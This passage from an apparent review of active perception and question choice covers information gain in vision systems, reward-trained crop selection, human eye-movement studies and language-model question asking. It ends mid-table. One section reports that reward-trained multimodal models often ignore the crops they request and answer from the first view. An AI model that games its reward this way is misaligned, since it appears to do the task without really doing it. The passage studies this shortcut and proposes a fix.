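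Jahangiri and colleagues also describe a simpler rule, which ignores the classifier's errors and chooses the patch whose true contents are most uncertain. Geman (2016), in *Scene Interpretation by Entropy Pursuit*, used this rule in experiments with the same system. The rule can make poor choices when some classifiers are much worse than others. Suppose one patch has an even chance of containing a glass, but its classifier is wrong 40% of the time, so running it gains only 0.03 bits. Another patch has a 10% chance of containing a plate, and its classifier is always right, so running it gains 0.47 bits. The simpler rule gives the first patch a score of 1 bit and chooses it. Geman lists removing this approximation as future work.

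The rule doesn't account for how much computation each classifier takes either, but here Jahangiri and colleagues state the condition that makes this reasonable, which is that every classifier takes the same amount. That is roughly true of a network that rescales every patch to the same size. The face search doesn't meet the condition because it combines edge counts with a classifier.

Shared pixels are again a problem, because neighbouring patches of the same size overlap by 75%, but the model assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent of one another once the true contents are known. A reflection that looks like a glass in one patch will often look like a glass in the next, so the program may count the same error several times as separate evidence. The model of the table can correct some of these errors, for instance when a "glass" appears where glasses rarely stand.

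Jahangiri and colleagues report that the program makes accurate decisions after processing a small fraction of the patches, and that it moves from broad questions to specific ones without being programmed to. Geman compared the program's results after 10, 30, 60 and 140 questions with those from the same number of random questions and from running every classifier. Even 140 questions cover only about 14% of the patches. However, these comparisons are based on the number of classifiers run, and the program must also generate a new set of random scenes before each choice, so computing time does not fall by the same proportion. Geman calls the system a proof of concept.

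### Training a network to choose the question

Later versions of information pursuit use the sequence of questions to explain how a program classifies an image. A program might identify a bird by checking whether it has a red breast, then whether it has a hooked beak, and so on, and the answers form the explanation. *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) describes how the method developed.

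The first version learned a joint probability model of the answers and labels, and used it to calculate the information gain of each question. This takes too much computation for complex images. The next version, variational information pursuit, trains two neural networks instead. The querier receives the questions and answers so far and returns the next question. The classifier receives the same history plus the new answer and returns a probability for each label.

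Training adjusts both networks to bring the classifier's probabilities as close as possible to the correct ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. On average, this is the same as minimizing the logarithmic loss, under which the value of a question equals its expected information gain. An ideal querier therefore chooses the same questions as the original method without calculating information gain. The inventors of the variational version proved this for networks of unlimited capacity, but real networks can choose differently. Training starts with random sets of questions, because an untrained querier would choose poor ones, and later uses sequences that the querier has chosen.

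This version doesn't need to assume that errors are independent. The networks train on answers from the same image, so if two questions tend to have the same wrong answer, the classifier can learn to give the second little weight.

Kolek and colleagues also let the program learn its set of questions. Their system uses CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases as points in the same space, and treats a phrase as true of an image if the two align closely enough. Training moves each question through this space, but the program always uses the nearest real phrase, so people can still read the question. Training alternates between several updates of the two networks and one update of the questions, because changing a question makes part of what the querier has learned obsolete. On several image benchmarks, the learned questions led to better classification than questions written by people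 or language models.

The program stops when the entropy of the label falls below a threshold or after a fixed number of questions. Asking fewer questions makes the explanation shorter but saves hardly any computation, because CLIP processes the entire image before the first question and each answer then takes only a simple comparison.

### Learning where to look from reward

Most neural networks for vision process every part of an image equally. A road scene of 900 by 1,600 pixels has more than 1,800 times as many pixels as the 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits used to train early networks, and the computation grows at least in proportion. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaptiveNN, a system that examines only a few places in an image closely, as the human eye does.

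AdaptiveNN begins with a quick, coarse scan of the whole image. At each later step, one component determines whether to continue and, if so, which point to examine next. A large network processes a small region around that point, and the system combines the result with the information it has already gathered. The amount of computation depends on how many regions it examines, not on the size of the image.

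Ordinary training can adjust the network that processes each region, because small changes to the network produce small changes in the loss. This isn't true of choosing a location or deciding to stop, so Wang and colleagues train these choices by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they lead to a higher reward. The reward comes from the system's performance on the task, so nobody has to label the right places to look. AdaptiveNN therefore learns a policy instead of calculating the information gain of each location.

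| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Seven image-recognition benchmarks | 4 to 8 times less computation at the same accuracy |
| Recognizing signs in road scenes | 28 times less computation at the same accuracy |
| Controlling a robot from written instructions | 4 to 6 times less computation at the same performance |
| Finding varying numbers and types of target | About 90% success, against about 20% for earlier methods of this kind |

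AdaptiveNN saved the most computation on road scenes, where a sign covers a small part of the image and the rest matters little. It saved less on benchmarks where most images show one large object. This matches the theory, since choosing where to look helps more when most of the image is irrelevant. A user can also make AdaptiveNN examine fewer or more regions without retraining it. In a test on chest X-rays, it learned to focus on the diseased parts of the lungs, although its training labels indicated only whether each patient had pneumonia.

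### Multimodal models that choose image crops

Multimodal language models answer written questions about images. They often shrink the image first, then usually convert it into a fixed number of units called tokens, so small details may be hard to make out. Many newer systems let the model crop and enlarge part of the image before it answers.

*AIM-CoT* (2025) chooses these regions by calculating their information gain. It divides the image into fixed regions and picks out candidates using the model's attention, a measure of which parts influence its processing. It then estimates how informative each candidate would be, given the reasoning so far, and inserts the best ones. Estimating the gain requires an extra run of the model, but the average time per question stayed below 1.36 times that of an efficient baseline. In active testing for faces, using information gain reduced the total computation,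 but here it adds computation, which is worthwhile only if the answers improve.

Other systems learn from examples and rewards to request crops. *Starve to Perceive* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that such models often don't use the crops they request. In earlier experiments, some models remained almost as accurate when researchers replaced the crops with blank images. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reward. A model that can often answer correctly from the first view and general knowledge earns little extra reward by learning to search, which is harder and can go wrong.

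To fix this, they limit the number of tokens in every view during training. The first view is then too coarse for most questions, but a crop of a small area still shows it in detail. They first train the model on 7,000 example searches, then use reinforcement learning on 19,000 questions, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise.

The table shows average scores over several benchmarks that require close inspection. In the last column, each view also had a limit of 256 tokens during the test.

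| Model | Normal test | Limited test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 61.8 | 45.6 |
| Chain-of-Focus | 61.8 | 45.3 |
| Wu and colleagues' examples, then reinforcement learning without a token limit | 64.5 | 51.5 |
| Wu and colleagues' full method | 64.6 | 52.4 |

The starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 52.5 on the normal test, so the whole training process added about 12 points. Limiting the tokens during reinforcement learning added only 0.1 points on the normal test and 0.8 on the limited one (third row), though it halved training time. Most of the improvement came from the examples, which already used limited views, and from ordinary reinforcement learning.

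The systems in this section choose the next test or region in different ways:

| System | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Road tracking (Geman and Jedynak) | Calculates the expected entropy exactly |
| Face search (Sznitman and Jedynak) | Calculates information gain, with the Gini index in place of entropy |
| Table scenes (Jahangiri and colleagues) | Estimates information gain from random scenes that fit the evidence |
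| Variational information pursuit | Uses a network whose training approximates information gain |
| *AIM-CoT* | Calculates information gain for selected regions |
| AdaptiveNN (Wang and colleagues) | Learns a policy from reward |
| Limited-view training (Wu and colleagues) | Learns a policy from examples, then from reward |

Calculating information gain requires a model that predicts the result of each test, and poor predictions lead to poor choices. A policy learned from reward doesn't need such a model, and it can also account for the value of a correct answer. But it learns only what the reward requires, so if it is rewarded for correct answers and can guess them, it may not learn to examine the image closely.

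### What a zoom adds

When a crop corrects a wrong answer, one might conclude that the model lacked the necessary pixels. A crop also changes other things, however. It removes the surroundings and represents the same part of the image with more tokens. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated these effects by taking questions that three models got wrong at first and right after a zoom, and trying four remedies in order of cost:

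1. Give the model its stored tokens for the region again.
2. Remove the background, or process the region again at the same level of detail.
3. Enlarge the pixels the model has already received, which adds tokens but no new detail.
4. Supply the region from the original image at full resolution.

They also tried each remedy on a random region of the same size and counted a success only if the random region did not work as well.

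In the most demanding condition, the first view had 17 times fewer pixels than the original. Even then, enlarging pixels already in that view corrected 47–73% of the errors, depending on the benchmark, while enlarging a random region corrected 1–3%. Repeating the stored tokens corrected only 4–19%. When Ge and colleagues allowed any degree of enlargement, 68–94% of the errors could be corrected without new pixels.

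Enlarging the same pixels is strictly a computation, because it adds no new data. Fetching the full-resolution region gives the model new data, although the complete photograph may already have been in the computer's memory. Whether fetching is an observation or a computation therefore depends on whether the reasoner is the model or the whole program. For the model, most of these errors called for a computation, so a system could try enlarging the pixels it already has before fetching more.

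The study covers only errors that zooming can correct, and Ge and colleagues supplied the right region each time. A model that has to find the region itself will do worse. Zooming also turned between 3 and 53 right answers into wrong ones in each combination of model, benchmark and resolution.

### Tests of active looking

A high score doesn't show that a model chose well where to look. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Visual Perception* that success at a task may come from a better model or more data. To isolate the benefit of choosing where to look, researchers need to compare the model's choices with simpler strategies, as Geman did with random questions.

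In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) designed questions that are very hard to answer from a single description of the image. Their benchmark, ActiveVision, has 17 types of task. A model might have to count the closed loops in a tangle of rope, follow a winding path and list the labels along it, or find small differences between two sets of shapes. An image generator made the pictures look realistic while keeping the layout that determines the right answer.

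Without tools, GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested, with 10.6% of its answers correct. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% right. The table compares three people with models that could write and run code.

| Who answered | Correct answers | Average time per question | Computing cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 96.1% | 34 seconds | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8, writing and running code | 24.7% | 14.7 minutes | $4.23 |
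| GPT-5.5, writing and running code | 37.6% | 12.5 minutes | $2.74 |
| Claude Fable 5, writing and running code | 50.6% | 13.9 minutes | $7.63 |

With only 85 questions, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be chance. More reasoning without tools hardly narrowed that gap. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 10.6% at its highest, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per question. At the lowest setting, it did no better with the image than without it.

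On counting tasks, the models missed a larger share of the objects as the number of objects grew. When following a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and none completed a path correctly on the three tasks that asked for an ordered list. When comparing shapes, they tended to answer that nothing had changed. They had more computing time available, but they either stopped before examining everything or spent the time on reasoning that didn't extract the needed details.

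Writing code helped with tasks that a reliable program could do, such as comparing shapes with a template. It helped less with following paths, and no agent solved any of the rope tangles. Shadows and textures often caused errors in the code's results, and the agents failed to notice. In one maze, the code classified a shadowed hedge as an open path, and the agent accepted the resulting route, in effect overestimating the reliability of its own computation.

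Newer models score much higher on another test that involves repeated inspection. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models 161 questions about scientific images, along with tools for viewing the images and running code. It counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly all three times. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Its questions differ from ActiveVision's, so these scores do not show how far the newer models have closed the gap with people on tasks such as following a path.

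Looking more did not always improve the score, and Artificial Analysis found that more intelligent models tended to use fewer tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. One question asked for the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, which the model had to read from a scale at the side of the image. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns. Sonnet measured the spot's position and drew guide lines, and it answered correctly in 18 turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed images 20 times, but gave the wrong range. It had apparently measured the position of the printed label instead of the spot, and further checks of the label's position could not correct the mistake.

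## How people choose where to look and what to ask

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they move their eyes two or three times a second. Vision scientists call the jumps saccades and the pauses between them fixations. Each fixation is an observation because it brings in new data. People can also ask somebody a question. When they keep their eyes still and process some objects more thoroughly than others, they are choosing between computations.

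Psychologists have compared all of these choices with models of an optimal reasoner. Getting results as good as a model's does not by itself show that people calculate the quantity it maximizes, such as expected information gain. They may instead follow a simple rule that picks much the same options in that particular task.

### The ideal searcher

Najemnik and Geisler (2005), in *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*, asked how someone with human eyes should search for a small striped patch in a field of visual noise. They were their own two main observers. They first measured how well each of them could detect the patch at 25 places in the field of view while looking straight ahead. This gave them a visibility map for each observer, showing how quickly the patch becomes harder to see as it gets further from the centre of gaze. They then hid the patch at one of 85 locations and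 compared the observers with a simulated "ideal searcher" that had the same visibility map:

1. During each fixation, the searcher takes in a noisy signal from all 85 locations at once.
2. It updates the probability of every location by Bayes' rule. A location's signal counts in proportion to the square of the patch's visibility there, and the searcher remembers all earlier signals perfectly.
3. If one location's probability is above a threshold, the searcher stops and reports that location.
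4. Otherwise, it calculates for every possible next fixation how likely it would then be to name the right location, and looks where that probability is highest.

In symbols, step 4 chooses the point k that maximizes

Σ p(i) × P(correct | target at i, gaze at k)

where i runs over the 85 locations and p(i) is the present probability of each.

The best place to look often differs from the target's most likely location. Suppose three possible locations remain, one on the left with probability 0.4 and two close together on the right with probability 0.3 each, and a person sees clearly only what is near the centre of their gaze. If they look left, they find the target 40% of the time and otherwise have to guess between the other two locations, so their overall chance of success is 70%. If they look between the two locations on the right, they see both, and if neither contains the target, it must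 be on the left, so their chance of success is 100%.

In step 4, the "ideal" searcher chooses the fixation that maximizes its chance of guessing right, not the one that most reduces entropy. It plans only one fixation ahead, so a searcher that planned several together might need fewer.

Najemnik and Geisler tested two levels of noise and six levels of visibility. In all twelve conditions, two observers needed almost as few fixations as the ideal searcher. A third observer, who didn't know the purpose of the study, performed similarly. People did far better than a simulated searcher that chose where to look at random but was otherwise ideal, even when the simulated searcher never looked at the same place twice.

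A searcher that always looked at the most likely location needed only 0.5 to 2 more fixations than the ideal searcher, so the number of fixations is a poor test of how people choose where to look. Najemnik and Geisler's other evidence against the simpler rule was where the fixations fell. Those of both the observers and the ideal searcher formed a ring about five degrees from the centre of the display, but those of the simpler searcher didn't.

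Najemnik and Geisler also found that perfect memory hardly helps. The probability that the ideal searcher assigns to the true location rises steeply just before it finds the target, so detailed signals from more than one or two fixations earlier add little. A rough memory of where one has already looked is enough. They did not intend their searcher as a plausible model of human vision, but they concluded that people calculate something close to an accurate probability map and use it to choose where to look.

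### A random walk that does as well

Calculating the expected benefit of every possible fixation several times a second would take a lot of computation. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* (Clarke, Nowakowska and Hunt, 2019) describes a much simpler model. It draws each saccade at random from those that people made from the same part of the display. After each saccade, its chance of detecting the target depends on the target's distance and contrast. The model uses no information about the picture and keeps no record of earlier fixations, yet it finds the target in about as many fixations as people do.

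Najemnik and Geisler's random searcher did badly because it jumped anywhere in the display, most often about seven degrees away, whereas people's saccades were most often about three degrees long. Clarke and colleagues' model uses the lengths and directions of human saccades. This gives it a large advantage, because the target's visibility and the history of the search may have shaped those saccades, as James, Reuther and colleagues (2019) note in *Inefficient Eye Movements*. The model shows that good habits could produce efficient search, but it doesn't explain where the habits came from.

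Clarke and colleagues list several such habits. People look towards the centre of a picture, move their eyes sideways more than up and down, and tend to look first at the left half. They begin with long saccades and short fixations, then shift to short saccades and long fixations, even when this order isn't optimal. Clarke and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured these habits because they let people search well without complex calculation.

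### When the best place to look changes

*Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets* (Morvan and Maloney, 2012) describes a task in which a habit and a calculation lead to different choices. Three grey squares appear in a row, and the observer makes a single saccade to one of them. After the saccade, a white dot appears in the left or right square with equal probability, never in the middle one. The observer earns a little money for correctly reporting whether the dot is near the top or bottom of its square.

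Suppose an observer is always right when looking straight at the dot, right 95% of the time when it is 6 degrees away, 70% at 12 degrees, and 50% at 24 degrees, which is guessing. If neighboring squares are 6 degrees apart, the observer is right 95% of the time when looking at the middle square and (100 + 70) / 2 = 85% when looking at a side square. If they are 12 degrees apart, the middle square gives 70% and a side square gives (100 + 50) / 2 = 75%. The observer should therefore look at the middle square up to some spacing and at a side square beyond it.

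Morvan and Maloney calculated the critical spacing for each observer from a separate test of peripheral vision. None of the observers changed strategy when the spacing changed, and none did in a second experiment that varied the size of the squares. On average, they made the better choice 57% of the time, barely more often than chance, and they did no better when they took longer to decide.

Only five people took part, but James and colleagues report that Clarke and Hunt found the same failure in larger groups and in other tasks, such as choosing where to stand to throw objects at one of two targets. Misjudging their own ability doesn't seem to be the reason people fail, because in a throwing task their estimates of their chances of a hit were very close to their actual accuracy.

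James and colleagues tested whether people just weren't trying. They turned the task into a game in which 18 students collected fish for a cartoon penguin, and compared these students with 12 people who had done the ordinary version. The players reported the dot more accurately, but they were no better at choosing where to look.

These experiments are strong evidence that people don't calculate the expected benefit of each fixation in this task. They are weaker evidence about ordinary search, where faint signals from the target are already present and can draw the eye. In the experiments, the dot appears only after the saccade, so the observer must predict how well they will see something that isn't there yet.

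Nowakowska and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary search, using displays in which the target would be obvious at a glance in one half and hard to spot in the other. Looking at the easy half gains nothing, because peripheral vision already covers it. James and colleagues report that a few participants looked almost only at the hard half, but others used a wide range of strategies. People who used better strategies found the target faster, and the differences between individuals were stable over time. The average for such a group can look moderately efficient even if few individuals in it are moderately efficient.

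People also overlook how the value of a look depends on the final decision. In *Very Slow Search and Reach*, observers had to find and touch a target among six objects, two on one side and four on the other. If each look shows only one object, the first look gains 0.65 bits about which object is the target, whichever object it shows. But two looks on the smaller side also settle which side the hand should move towards, while two looks on the larger side that don't find the target leave two possible objects on each side. The best plan is therefore to start moving the hand towards the larger group while searching the smaller one. Observers didn't search in the order that narrowed down the target's position fastest.

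How efficiently people choose where to look also depends on the number of targets. *Efficient Saccade Planning Requires Time and Clear Choices* (Ghahghaei and Verghese, 2015) contrasts the efficient search for a single target with earlier results on searching for an unknown number of targets in noise. In that earlier work, people chose fixations inefficiently, especially under time pressure.

### Memory and the effort of moving the eyes

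One reply is that the ideal searcher doesn't have the limits that people have. Long saccades take more time than short ones, land less accurately and interrupt vision more. Zhou and Yu (2021), in *Human visual search follows a suboptimal Bayesian strategy*, built these limits into a model of where people look and for how long. The simulated searcher gathers evidence during a fixation and moves on once the target is unlikely enough to be there. It then looks where the expected information gain is highest, after a penalty for distance. Its saccades can land in the wrong place, and it remembers only its most recent fixations.

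Zhou and Yu fitted the model to four people and tested it on six others. It matched their eye movements best with a memory of about eight fixations, including the current one. Versions without the limits made too many long saccades and drifted towards the edge of the display as the search went on. These versions also produced the ring of fixations that Najemnik and Geisler had found, but Zhou and Yu's participants spread their fixations more evenly. This removes some of the evidence that people choose where to look the way the ideal searcher does.

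Avoiding long saccades may be the best policy overall if they have drawbacks, although Zhou and Yu call the human strategy suboptimal. But a different penalty for long saccades could make a different habit look optimal, and the model's success doesn't show that its penalty matches the real drawbacks, because Zhou and Yu fitted the model to eye movements.

This reply also doesn't explain the failures with the three squares. Each trial allowed only one saccade, so there were no earlier fixations to remember. In James and colleagues' version, the starting point was midway between the middle square and one of the side squares, so those two squares were equally far away. The only effort left that could explain the choices is that of working out which square to look at.

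### Gaze and the colours of a scene

In *Directing gaze to maximize surface color information from natural scenes*, Foster, Amano and Nascimento (2026) estimated how much information the eye's colour receptors could provide about the surfaces in a scene from the points that people fixated. They used 20 scenes in which people had searched for a small target and seven that people had viewed freely, without searching for anything in particular.

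In the search task, the fixated points supplied a median of 5.8 bits, enough to tell apart about 57 surfaces. This was 81% or 86% of the estimated maximum, depending on how the calculation treated the eye's small involuntary movements. The figures for free viewing were 85% and 87%. Foster and colleagues suggest that people tend to direct their gaze to maximize this information.

However, random points do nearly as well. The median advantage of human fixations over random ones was 0.5 bits in the search task and 0.7 bits in free viewing. Random points would therefore reach roughly three quarters of the maximum in the search task. The advantage is modest, since half a bit multiplies the number of distinguishable surfaces by about 1.4.

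Foster and colleagues pooled the fixations for each scene and didn't try to predict individual ones. A neural network that predicts where people look got a median of 6.1 bits on the search scenes, even though it sometimes chose quite different places from the ones people looked at. Evidently many patterns of gaze collect about the same amount of colour information, so we can't learn much from the total about how people choose where to look next.

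### Dividing attention among moving objects

People can shift their attention without moving their eyes. In *adaptive computation*, a model from a group at Yale University, attention is a way of rationing small perceptual computations, such as those that refine the estimate of an object's position or speed (Mario Belledonne and colleagues, *Adaptive computation as a new mechanism of dynamic human attention*, 2026). An early version already divided partial updates of belief among objects and moments (Butkus, Belledonne and colleagues, *Modeling temporal attention in dynamic scenes*, 2020).

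The test case is multiple object tracking. Eight identical circles appear on a screen, four of them light up briefly as targets, and then all eight move around at random. The participant has to keep track of the four. The model does the same task as follows:

1. It maintains several hypotheses about where each object is and which objects are the targets.
2. For each object, it estimates how much further computation would change its picture of the object, and how much the probabilities of which objects are targets would change as a result. The product of the two is the object's relevance to the task.
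3. It gives more computations to objects with higher relevance, and performs more computations in total when relevance is high.

A target passing close to a distractor needs a lot of computation, while an object far from any other needs little, because refining its position wouldn't change the answer. If a target completely overlaps a stationary distractor, and nothing in their past motion distinguishes them, the probability stays at 50% however much the model computes. The target's relevance then falls, and the model shifts its computation to other objects. A model that always refined its estimate of the most uncertain object would keep computing on the overlapping pair.

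This score resembles the value of a computation because it depends on the effect on the decision. But it measures how much the decision would change rather than how much it would improve, and the model doesn't optimize the sequence of computations.

Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Filters Distractions to Stay Focused on a Goal* describes how the researchers measured where people attend from moment to moment. They briefly flashed dots on the objects, and participants pressed the space bar whenever they noticed one. The model predicts that people will notice a dot more often when it is near the "attention centroid", the average position of the targets weighted by their relevance.

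The Yale group compared this prediction with simple rules based on the unweighted centre of the targets, the distance from the middle of the screen, or the nearest distractor. On trials where participants tracked all four targets correctly, the centroid explained 54% of the variation in how often people noticed the dots. The unweighted centre explained 42%, the distance from the middle of the screen 24%, and the nearest distractor 15%. The next table shows the results of combining the simple rules at three levels of tracking load.

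| Predictor | Low load | Moderate load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention centroid | 67% | 74% | 70% |
| Centre of the targets and middle of the screen | 63% | 64% | 53% |
| Centre of the targets and nearest distractor | 66% | 70% | 57% |
| Centre of the targets and centre of the distractors | 66% | 68% | 62% |

The centroid's advantage over the combined rules was statistically reliable only at high load. When tracking is easy, attending to the middle of the targets matches the model almost perfectly.

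The centroid also adds an assumption about how attention spreads across space. On its own, the number of computations the model allocates to an object explained only 12% of the variation in detection, and the object's relevance explained 13%. Most of the predictive success therefore comes from combining relevance with position, and other ways of allocating computation might also predict detection well with the same spatial assumption.

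In another experiment, the researchers varied the number and speed of the distractors and asked participants how hard each trial had been. The more computation the model used, the harder people rated the trial. But felt effort may not be a simple sum of the computation performed. Belledonne, Yildirim and Scholl (2024), in *The nature and computation of attentional effort*, had people report their effort continuously with a dial while tracking and then rate the whole trial. The final rating depended mainly on the most effortful moment and the last moments, not on the average.

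Brain recordings raise a further difficulty. Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, made targets and distractors flicker at different rates, so each produced a separate signal in the brain's electrical activity. Attention strengthens the targets' signal relative to the distractors'. When 17 participants tracked four of eight discs, accuracy fell from 97% to 82% as the discs moved faster, but the strengthening didn't change reliably. In a test with 41 participants, accuracy fell from 86% to 77% as the number of discs rose from 8 to 16, but the strengthening stayed the same or rose slightly.

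Adamian and colleagues conclude that people allocate attention according to their goals, not the difficulty of the display. Adaptive computation, however, responds whenever a target and a distractor come close together. Both results can still be right, because the recordings averaged over all the targets and several seconds, which would hide brief shifts from one target to another, and because a stronger signal is not the same as more computation. But the recordings give no sign of the extra effort that the model predicts for difficult displays.

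### Which feature to check

Experiments on which questions people ask can separate the possible aims more cleanly, because the researcher controls the probabilities. *Experience Matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) used a computer search to find problems on which information gain and competing measures made very different predictions. Participants learned by trial and error to sort pictures of plankton into two species. The researchers then hid the features that distinguished the species and let participants uncover one before deciding.

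Suppose 70% of specimens belong to species A and 30% to species B. Half of the A specimens and none of the B specimens have a dark claw, while 30% of the B specimens and none of the A specimens have a yellow eye.

| Feature uncovered | Expected information gain (bits) | Chance of certainty | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| Claw | 0.23 | 35% | 70% |
| Eye | 0.17 | 9% | 79% |

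The claw is more informative, but A remains the better guess whatever the claw looks like, while the eye's appearance sometimes changes which guess is better. Participants who had learned from experience generally preferred the feature that most raised the chance of a right answer. This preference explained their choices better than information gain or the simple rule of choosing the feature most likely to give certainty. People who received the same kind of probabilities as written statistics behaved differently.

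The result is evidence against a general human drive to reduce entropy, at least when the task is to name a category. It doesn't show that participants calculated probabilities. They could have learned over many practice trials which feature tended to change their answer, and the difference between learning from experience and reading statistics fits that explanation.

### Splitting the possibilities

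In the twenty-questions game, children ask broader questions as they grow older. In *On Asking Questions*, Mosher and Hornsby (1966) showed children 42 pictures and asked them to find the one the experimenter had in mind. Six-year-olds mostly asked about one picture at a time, while eleven-year-olds mostly asked questions that divided the pictures into groups.

Asking about a single possibility can be sensible when it is much more likely than the rest. Ruggeri and Lombrozo (2015), in *Children Adapt Their Questions to Achieve Efficient Search*, asked 7- to 8-year-olds, 9- to 11-year-olds and 17- to 18-year-olds to find the cause of an event. The youngest children asked about single causes more often than the older groups did. But every age group asked about several causes at once more often when the causes were equally likely than when some were much more likely than others.

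When the pictures are equally likely, a player can find the most informative question just by counting, so success at this game is weak evidence that players estimate entropy.

In *Stepwise versus Globally Optimal Search in Children and Adults*, Meder, Nelson and colleagues (2019) used games in which the best first question is not the one with the highest immediate gain, as in the example of the five places A to E. They tested 52 children aged about 8, 99 aged about 10, and 101 adults. The children searched as efficiently as the adults, but both groups were mostly greedy, choosing the question that looked best for the next step rather than the one that was best over the whole game.

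### Questions that expect a yes

People often test an idea by checking cases where they expect the answer to be yes. Wason (1960), in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Many students thought of something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", and proposed triples like 8, 10, 12. These also fitted the real rule, so the answer was always yes and could not show them that their rule was too narrow. Only six students announced the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

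Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that the "positive test strategy" of testing cases that fit one's favourite rule is often sensible, but fails in Wason's task because the true rule is broad. Calculating information gain shows why the strategy is often sensible. Suppose someone gives a favourite rule a probability of 0.2, and each of the many other possible rules covers a random 5% of cases. A case that fits the favourite gets a yes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, so testing it gains 0.80 bits of information on average. A case that doesn't fit gets a yes with probability 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so testing it gains 0.24 bits on average.

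If the other rules each cover 80% of cases instead, the order reverses. Testing a case that fits the favourite now yields 0.63 bits, and testing one that doesn't fit yields 0.94. Someone who always runs positive tests will therefore look like an expert experimenter when rules are narrow and a biased one when they are broad.

Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2015), in *Strategies to Intervene on Causal Systems Are Adaptively Selected*, found that the same people used both information gain and positive testing when they switched on parts of a system to work out how the parts affected one another. A mixture of the two strategies described their choices best. They relied more on information gain after finding that positive tests had worked poorly, and more on positive tests under time pressure. These shifts are what we would expect if people weigh the benefit of a better question against the effort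 of finding it, but they don't show that people make this trade-off optimally.

### Where the questions come from

In *Asking the Right Questions about the Psychology of Human Inquiry*, Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis (2019) criticize the theory that people choose questions the way a good scientist designs experiments. Calculating information gain requires a set of hypotheses, a list of possible questions and a probability for each answer. In most experiments the researcher supplies all of these, but outside the laboratory people have to come up with them on their own. The theory doesn't explain how they do this or what makes them start asking.

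Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, studied how people invent questions separately from how they evaluate them. Participants saw a partly uncovered board from a game like Battleship and could ask any question with a short answer, such as how long the red ship was. Their questions were varied and useful, but rarely the best available. When other participants chose from a list of questions, they strongly preferred the best ones. People can therefore recognize a highly informative question much more reliably than they can think of one, so an experiment that provides the list tests only the easier part of the task.

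## How language models choose questions and spend reasoning

A language model that lacks information can ask someone for it, which is an observation, or keep reasoning about what it already has, which is a computation. Researchers mostly study the two separately. They usually score a question by its expected information gain. They score reasoning by how much it improves the final answer, minus a penalty for each token (a word fragment that the model reads or writes).

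### Scoring a question in ordinary language

A model playing twenty questions about animals has no list of hypotheses, questions or probabilities. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, describe how to get all three from the model itself, following an earlier method called BED-LLM:

1. Ask the model to name animals that fit the answers so far.
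2. Discard any animal that the model judges inconsistent with an earlier answer, and ask for more if too few remain.
3. Have the model propose several questions.
4. For each animal and each question, get the model's probability that the answer would be yes.
5. Score each question from these predictions and ask the best one.

If there are N animals and pₙ is the predicted probability of a yes for the nth, the score is

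gain ≈ h(average of the pₙ) − average of the h(pₙ)

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. As in the game with noisy answers, the second term removes the uncertainty that would remain even if the player knew the target.

Suppose the model has named ten animals, five of which live in water. For "Does it live in water?", it predicts yes with 95% probability for those five and 5% for the others. The average is 50%, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the animal would reduce this to 0.29 bits, so the question gains 0.71 bits. For "Is it cute?", the model predicts yes with 60% probability for five animals and 40% for the rest. The average is again 50%, but the question gains only 0.03 bits, because people would disagree about the answer for any given animal.

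With 15 animals and 15 questions, each turn requires 225 predictions. Hartmann and colleagues found that BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long per game as the same model did when it chose questions freely.

The score also depends on the model's beliefs at every step. If the model names only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" scores zero, although it may be the best question. In the tests by Hartmann and colleagues, a model with 14 billion parameters found fewer animals with BED-LLM than without it.

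Models may make errors when they revise their beliefs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models' stated probabilities are consistent and whether they follow Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. A model that gives 60% to an event and 50% to its opposite fails the first test, because it would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Models that reasoned and could run code did far better, and closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. A current model that can do both can therefore probably update well. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the starting probabilities when they compared models with exact Bayesian updating, and correct updating can't add an animal that the model failed to name.

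### Whether reasoning improves the questions

Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, had models identify one of the world's 40 largest cities by asking yes-or-no questions, in at most 30 turns. A second model answered the questions, and a third crossed off the cities that each answer ruled out. The table shows results for the harder version, in which the questioning model saw only the conversation, not the list of cities. Each row covers 120 games.

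| Player | Reasoning | Games won | Average turns | Bits gained per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
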